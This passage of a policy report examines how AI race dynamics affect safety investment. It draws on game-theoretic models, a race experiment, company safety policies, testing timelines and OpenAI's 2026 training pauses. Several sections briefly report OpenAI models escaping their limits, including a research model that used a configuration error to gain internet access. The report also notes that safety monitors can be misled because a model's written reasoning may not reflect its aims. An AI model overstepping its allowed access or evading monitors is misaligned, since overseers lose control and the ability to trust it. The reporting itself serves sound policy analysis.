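Under the common rule, only the 0.25% remains. The size of the contest's effect, which looks overwhelming, is largely an assumption. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on making AI more capable, then attributed to the contest whatever the other two pressures could not explain. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from a measurement.

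How much of the danger the contest explains also depends on the order in which Gan removes the two pressures. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between a 75% and a 6% chance of catastrophe, but removing it after the shared-danger problem closes only 39%. The pressures multiply each other because a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds more strongly to the prize. The average over both orders is 65%, and falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%.

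In the same model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves little. If one of the three adopts the slow pace, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Requiring all three to raise safety spending from 5% to 25% of their computing power also achieves little, because they respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe is still about 54%.

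Openness would do much more, because if every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would choose the slow pace themselves. Gan notes that in practice laboratories release findings late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would gain access to the published findings too.

### When competition makes AI safer

A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice loses money and reputation, so it has its own reasons to make the chatbot safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such incentives in an industry where one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build it into their services. In the model, safety spending reduces accidents, which lowers a firm's costs and helps it win customers from rivals.

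In Tsoy's model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. When products are moderately similar and the accident curve is simple (γ = 0.5 and β = 1), two competing firms aim for a safety level about 15% above the one that would maximise their joint profit. With five firms, the gap is about 53%.

However, more competitors do not always bring more safety. In the same example, each of five firms aims for a safety level about 17% lower than each of two firms would, because competition also reduces the profits that safety protects. The supplier of the language model may also invest too little in safety, because this work benefits all its customers but they do not pay the supplier its full value.

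Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so these results do not contradict the race models. The models reach opposite results mainly because they differ on two assumptions:

| Model | Who suffers from an accident | What safety does to a competitor | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team | Slows it down | Usually less safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | Slows it down | Racing or restraint, depending on the danger |
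| Gan | Every laboratory | Uses computing power; its level is fixed | Faster development and more danger |
| Tsoy | The firm that uses the AI | Lowers its costs | More safety than is best for joint profit |

Whether developers invest in safety does not depend only on who bears the harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk falls only on the developer that skips precautions. That developer has a reason to be careful that is missing when everyone shares the damage, but precautions still cost money and slow development.

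*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms deploy AI too early when the first to do so gains a large advantage. But they may wait too long if they can learn from a rival's mistakes at no cost to themselves.

### What changes when the players are states

Tsoy's model suits a company choosing a chatbot, but it fits two governments seeking military power less well because they do not compete for customers who can leave after an accident. The models in which a disaster harms every competitor fit them better, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But states have more at stake than profit. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between them could also cause a war, partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way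 they count missiles, so each side might believe it would win.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that losing to a rival could be no worse than a disaster. Roussel and colleagues also allow the disaster to be far worse than losing, and measure its harm, C, relative to the value of a safe victory.

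A simplified case shows why that matters. Suppose that the states are equal, that the winner takes everything and that a state which races alone is sure to win unless a catastrophe happens. One state's payoffs are then:

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| It races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 is more than 0.85 − 0.15C, that is, when C is above about 2.3. If the rival races, racing is better by 0.425 however bad the catastrophe would be, because the state faces the same danger either way. Fear of disaster can therefore make a joint pause stable, but two equal states may still race if neither trusts the other to stop.

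The full model also allows unequal states, which gives four kinds of outcome:

- Both states pause, because each thinks the danger outweighs anything it could win.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each needs to trust the other.
- The leader pauses, while the follower sees a chance to overtake it and races.

The deciding factor is how dangerous each government believes AI to be. Roussel and his co-authors cite expert statements and opinion polls to argue that this perceived danger is rising. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the algebra for themselves.

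Two models from the research organisation RAND give less reason for hope. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. The possibility of new weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes the problem worse. Another RAND report compares the perceived benefit of being first with the perceived risks, and suggests that governments will continue to have reasons to speed up.

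*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest between two identical players and describes this as consistent with the US–China rivalry. That assumption is doubtful while American companies have a lead and far more computing power. The model also fixes the rate at which both sides learn about safety, so it cannot show whether rivalry makes them invest less in safety.

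### What restricting a rival would change

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows.

Restrictions on the follower lengthen that time. Gan uses slower research to represent limits on hardware and slower copying to represent better protection of the leader's methods:

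| Change to the follower | Time to catch up with a stopped leader | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses for as long as it safely can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Its own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Copying from the leader halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

US chip controls resemble the model's limits on hardware, and action against distillation resembles its limit on copying. Either gives the leader more time, but the leader has to use that time for safety. In the model, halving copying lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 11 percentage points, nearly seven of which come from a longer pause.

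None of these models includes a ban on using a rival's AI tools. Under the formula s = Δ/e, a ban would raise the leader's safety (s) only if it increased the leader's advantage (Δ) by a larger proportion than it increased enmity (e). Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and that a ban widens the leader's advantage from 0.1 to 0.2. The leader's safety then rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the ban also raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 0.2.

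Keeping DeepSeek off government devices would probably not widen the American lead much, because it takes little revenue from a company that gives its models away. It could easily have a larger effect on enmity between the two countries. A broad ban might also leave Americans knowing less about Chinese AI if fewer companies ran and studied the models. That would matter most for a pact of mutual restraint, which depends on each side noticing when the other speeds up.

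Rules that slow only the leader can backfire. In Gan's example, a limit on monthly risk reduces the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. But it raises the combined danger from both countries from 80% to 97%, because it delays the leader late in the process and lets an unrestrained follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. This supports part of the political argument for speed, but only against this kind of rule. If the leader instead spends 5% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the combined danger falls to 41%.

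A joint pause avoids the problem if each country can detect cheating in time. Gan calculates that a 32% chance of catching a secret programme before it succeeds would be enough to deter it, given the payoffs in the example. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later would catch up faster. The two countries would have to monitor each other increasingly closely, and after about 19 months the cost would exceed what either gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would agree to start.

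If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chip controls could therefore make an agreement easier to police by keeping China further behind, unless they also led Beijing to refuse one.

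## What experiments and company records show about safety investment

Models of an AI race assume that competitors take more risks when they fall behind or expect a rival to cut corners. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and had each person play a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

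### A race between two players

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development, under these rules:

- A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half.
- Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
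- The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds.
- The player who had moved further won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it.
- A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

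Players could see each other's earlier choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The table shows what a player could expect from a nine-round race, with the points and the prize in the same units.

| Choices in all nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe player against a safe one | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
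| Safe player against an unsafe one | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, two players did much better if both stayed safe throughout. But a single unsafe choice was tempting in every group. Against a rival who always played safe, a player could win by half a step by playing unsafe in one of the nine rounds. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback and raised the player's expected score from about 59 points to 99.

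Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The maximum risk may have mattered so little partly because an occasional unsafe choice carried only a small penalty.

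The researchers then searched 2,888 later decisions for other patterns. The most reliable pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. If a player was level with their rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 84%, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to 65%. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

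The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 26% lower for each step a player was ahead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. When a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice were instead about 19% higher for each step ahead.

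### What players can tell us about laboratories and states

The experiment suggests that one competitor's risky behaviour can spread to another, even when neither likes taking risks. It does not show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed the technology alone. The researchers found the main patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect, since each choice depended on everything that had happened before it.

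Unlike a player in the game, an AI laboratory has managers who can argue for weeks over a release, regulators who can fine it, and customers who may leave after an accident. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm millions of other people. Governments differ even more from the players, because they have armies, allies and spies, and can negotiate treaties. Nothing in the game distinguished companies from countries, so it cannot show how rivalry between states differs from rivalry between companies.

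*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which cites the experiment, cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the commercial value of reliable products can encourage it. It recommends looking for effects on testing, safety margins and release dates in each setting, which for AI companies means examining their records.

### What companies spend on safety

The leading developers do not publish comparable figures for safety staff, spending or computing power, so most of the evidence comes from promises, leaks and occasional disclosures. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the team as OpenAI's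 only one dedicated to the technical problem of controlling future superhuman AI.

Researchers who need a figure for the whole industry have to assume one, as Gan did in setting safety research at 5% of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a rare current figure for one company. Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing takes additional computing power equal to about 20% of what those models use to produce their outputs. The figure excludes research on making models behave well, and it cannot be converted into a share of OpenAI's budget.

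The monitors are also imperfect because they partly rely on a model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect what the model is trying to do. Spending therefore measures effort, and is only a loose guide to safety.

### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test some new models for dangerous abilities, down from several months. Eight people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

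Both accounts could be accurate. Automated tests can cover in a day what once took a team weeks, but some dangers take time to find. One tester told the Financial Times that it took two months of testing to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities.

OpenAI has changed a good deal since then:

- It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Before the Hugging Face break-in, it covered only part of this work.
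- In September 2026 it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The long-term aim is a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear companies prepare.
- In November it let four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and on what the assessors may publish.

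Laws have begun to replace some voluntary promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices meet California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice.

OpenAI has not published how many days testers get for each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the time has grown again. The dates for one model, GPT-6 Astra, give a rough idea. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed on September 1 that it did, meaning Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By September 11, at most five weeks after the first warning, OpenAI had launched the most dangerous model it had ever classified, though it added safeguards in that time and had also tested the model earlier.

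### Policies that let a company follow its rivals

Most leading Western developers have a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model with "High" abilities needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" abilities also needs them during development.

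In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm the release, announce the change publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more cautious than the other developer. The clause covers developers anywhere, so a Chinese model could trigger it.

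Anthropic had made similar exceptions earlier. Its first policy, from September 2023, allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training AI models if its safeguards proved inadequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors rushed ahead. Anthropic says its commitment to developing AI safely has not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

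These clauses are the clearest written evidence that companies make safety conditional on what rivals do. They can be sensible, because one company's restraint achieves little if a similar model is already available without safeguards. But every rival can also learn from them that its own carelessness could loosen other companies' rules, and unsafe play spread in much the same way in the experiment. OpenAI's requirement that it remain more cautious than the other developer limits the decline in safeguards but does not prevent it.

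### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026, each time after one of its models had escaped its limits. On August 18 the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, citing the attack on Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking ability. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The announcement did not mention China.

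The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause affected the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

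A simple race model would not predict these pauses, because OpenAI paused before any rival had agreed to do the same. In August Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping altogether.

However, the pauses lasted only 25 days in total, about an eighth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. OpenAI could pause that long without losing its lead over China, though it risked losing ground to Anthropic and Google. Nobody knows whether it would have paused for six months, or whether it would have paused at all if a Chinese rival had been only weeks behind.

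Safety may not have been the only consideration either. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company short of computing power gives up less by delaying a training run, because it can use some of the chips to serve customers. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

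### Proposals to slow down together

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight. The Decoder reported that days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed.

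At the end of July, employees also asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Their statement did not ask for a pause itself. According to The Decoder's summary, they argued that no company or country could slow AI down alone. In September, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep advancing at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

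On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made more specific proposals. They suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 on that word, and one that gives it one tenth has a perplexity of 10, so a lower score is better.

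Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text. This objection is serious because OpenAI's August pause concerned that kind of training.

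The two companies agree that limits are needed but not yet on how to measure them, and neither has bound itself to one. A company that fears losing customers also benefits if its rivals slow down with it, so supporting a joint pause is weaker evidence of concern about safety than pausing alone would be. Both companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which, Gan notes, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an accord does not slow the race because each laboratory still gains just as much by going faster.

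### Safety work by Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish less about safety than the leading American ones. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, including China, lists 12 developers with frontier safety policies. Nine are American, and the others are Cohere (Canada), Naver (South Korea) and G42 (United Arab Emirates). None is Chinese, although China's Z.ai signed the 2024 international commitment that led to many of these policies.

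In December 2024, before R1 came out, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. In September 2025, DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in the journal Nature, eight months after the model became available to download.

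The best-known outside ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, the group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In December 2025 its panel of experts gave these grades:

| Developer | Country | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
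| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba | China | D− |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had both received an F five months earlier. The three companies with the highest grades are all Western, but Meta and xAI scored no higher than Z.ai and DeepSeek, so nationality alone does not explain the grades. The institute acknowledged in its July 2025 edition that it rewards voluntary disclosure, which is less common among Chinese companies, partly because they already face binding rules.

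Policy grades can differ from test results. The institute gave Z.ai and DeepSeek the same grade, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 later resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 had. Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to strengthen its safeguards, so a Chinese company gave up some speed for safety even while it was trying to catch up.

### What experts believe

In their report, Bengio and colleagues treat rivalry between companies and rivalry between countries as separate problems. A company that delays a model to run more tests may lose customers to a less careful competitor. A government may hesitate to impose rules that slow its own developers, particularly if it thinks other countries have no comparable rules. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how often either happens. They also find little evidence on whether companies keep their voluntary promises, and cite a study of earlier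 promises that found uneven compliance.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks over the next five years. The survey had three rounds, and between rounds the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before, and a chance of between 5% and 10% with practical safety measures in place.

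These percentages are averages of personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The survey's definition of a catastrophe also included any financial loss above $100 billion, a threshold much easier to reach than the alternative of a million deaths. The survey is even weaker evidence about China, because its definition of competitive dynamics covers both AI developers and "state-like actors". An expert worried only about competition between OpenAI and Google could have given the same answer as one worried only about competition between the US and China.

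### How much can be attributed to China?

If Chinese competition weakened safety at American companies, the clearest signs should appear after DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. One statement, made by Altman on January 27, fits well. He welcomed DeepSeek as an invigorating competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek sped up the releases themselves. OpenAI's o3-mini came out four days later, but Altman had announced on January 17 that it would arrive in about two weeks. On February 2 the company launched a research agent called deep research, and it did not publish the accompanying safety report until February 25. DeepSeek may have hastened that launch, but OpenAI has not disclosed its original schedule. On February 7 OpenAI (2025) said it remained committed to its voluntary safety promises from earlier summits.

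Other signs of haste predate R1. In July 2024, when DeepSeek was little known outside the industry, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date.

| Date | What happened | Reason that the company or its staff gave |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week | A planned launch date |
| October 2024 | Anthropic allowed itself to lower safeguards if a rival did | Any developer without equivalent safeguards |
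| January 2025 | OpenAI promised to bring releases forward | DeepSeek |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's staff described much shorter tests | Competitive pressure |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to lower safeguards if a rival did | Any developer without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone | Competitors in general |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | Its own models' behaviour |

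China appears explicitly in only one row, which concerns the speed of releases. Competition among American companies was already strong in 2024 and is enough to explain the other rows. Chinese companies may have added to that competition after January 2025, but these records cannot show by how much.

DeepSeek can also put pressure on an American laboratory in two ways. It competes for customers, as Google does and as a cheap model from France would. It also comes from China, which the US government regards as a military rival, and this gives companies an argument against regulation and officials a reason to accept that argument. Only the second kind of pressure depends on the rivalry between states, and it probably affects laws more than how long a company spends on testing.

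A better test would need the dates on which each company finished a model, gave it to testers and released it, for every major model since 2023. Researchers could then check whether testing time fell after January 2025 at companies that competed directly with DeepSeek, such as Meta with its free Llama models, and whether it fell less at companies that sold mainly to large businesses. They would also have to count the tests, since automation lets a company run more of them in fewer days. The assessors now working inside OpenAI could collect these figures there, but a comparison would require its rivals to share theirs.
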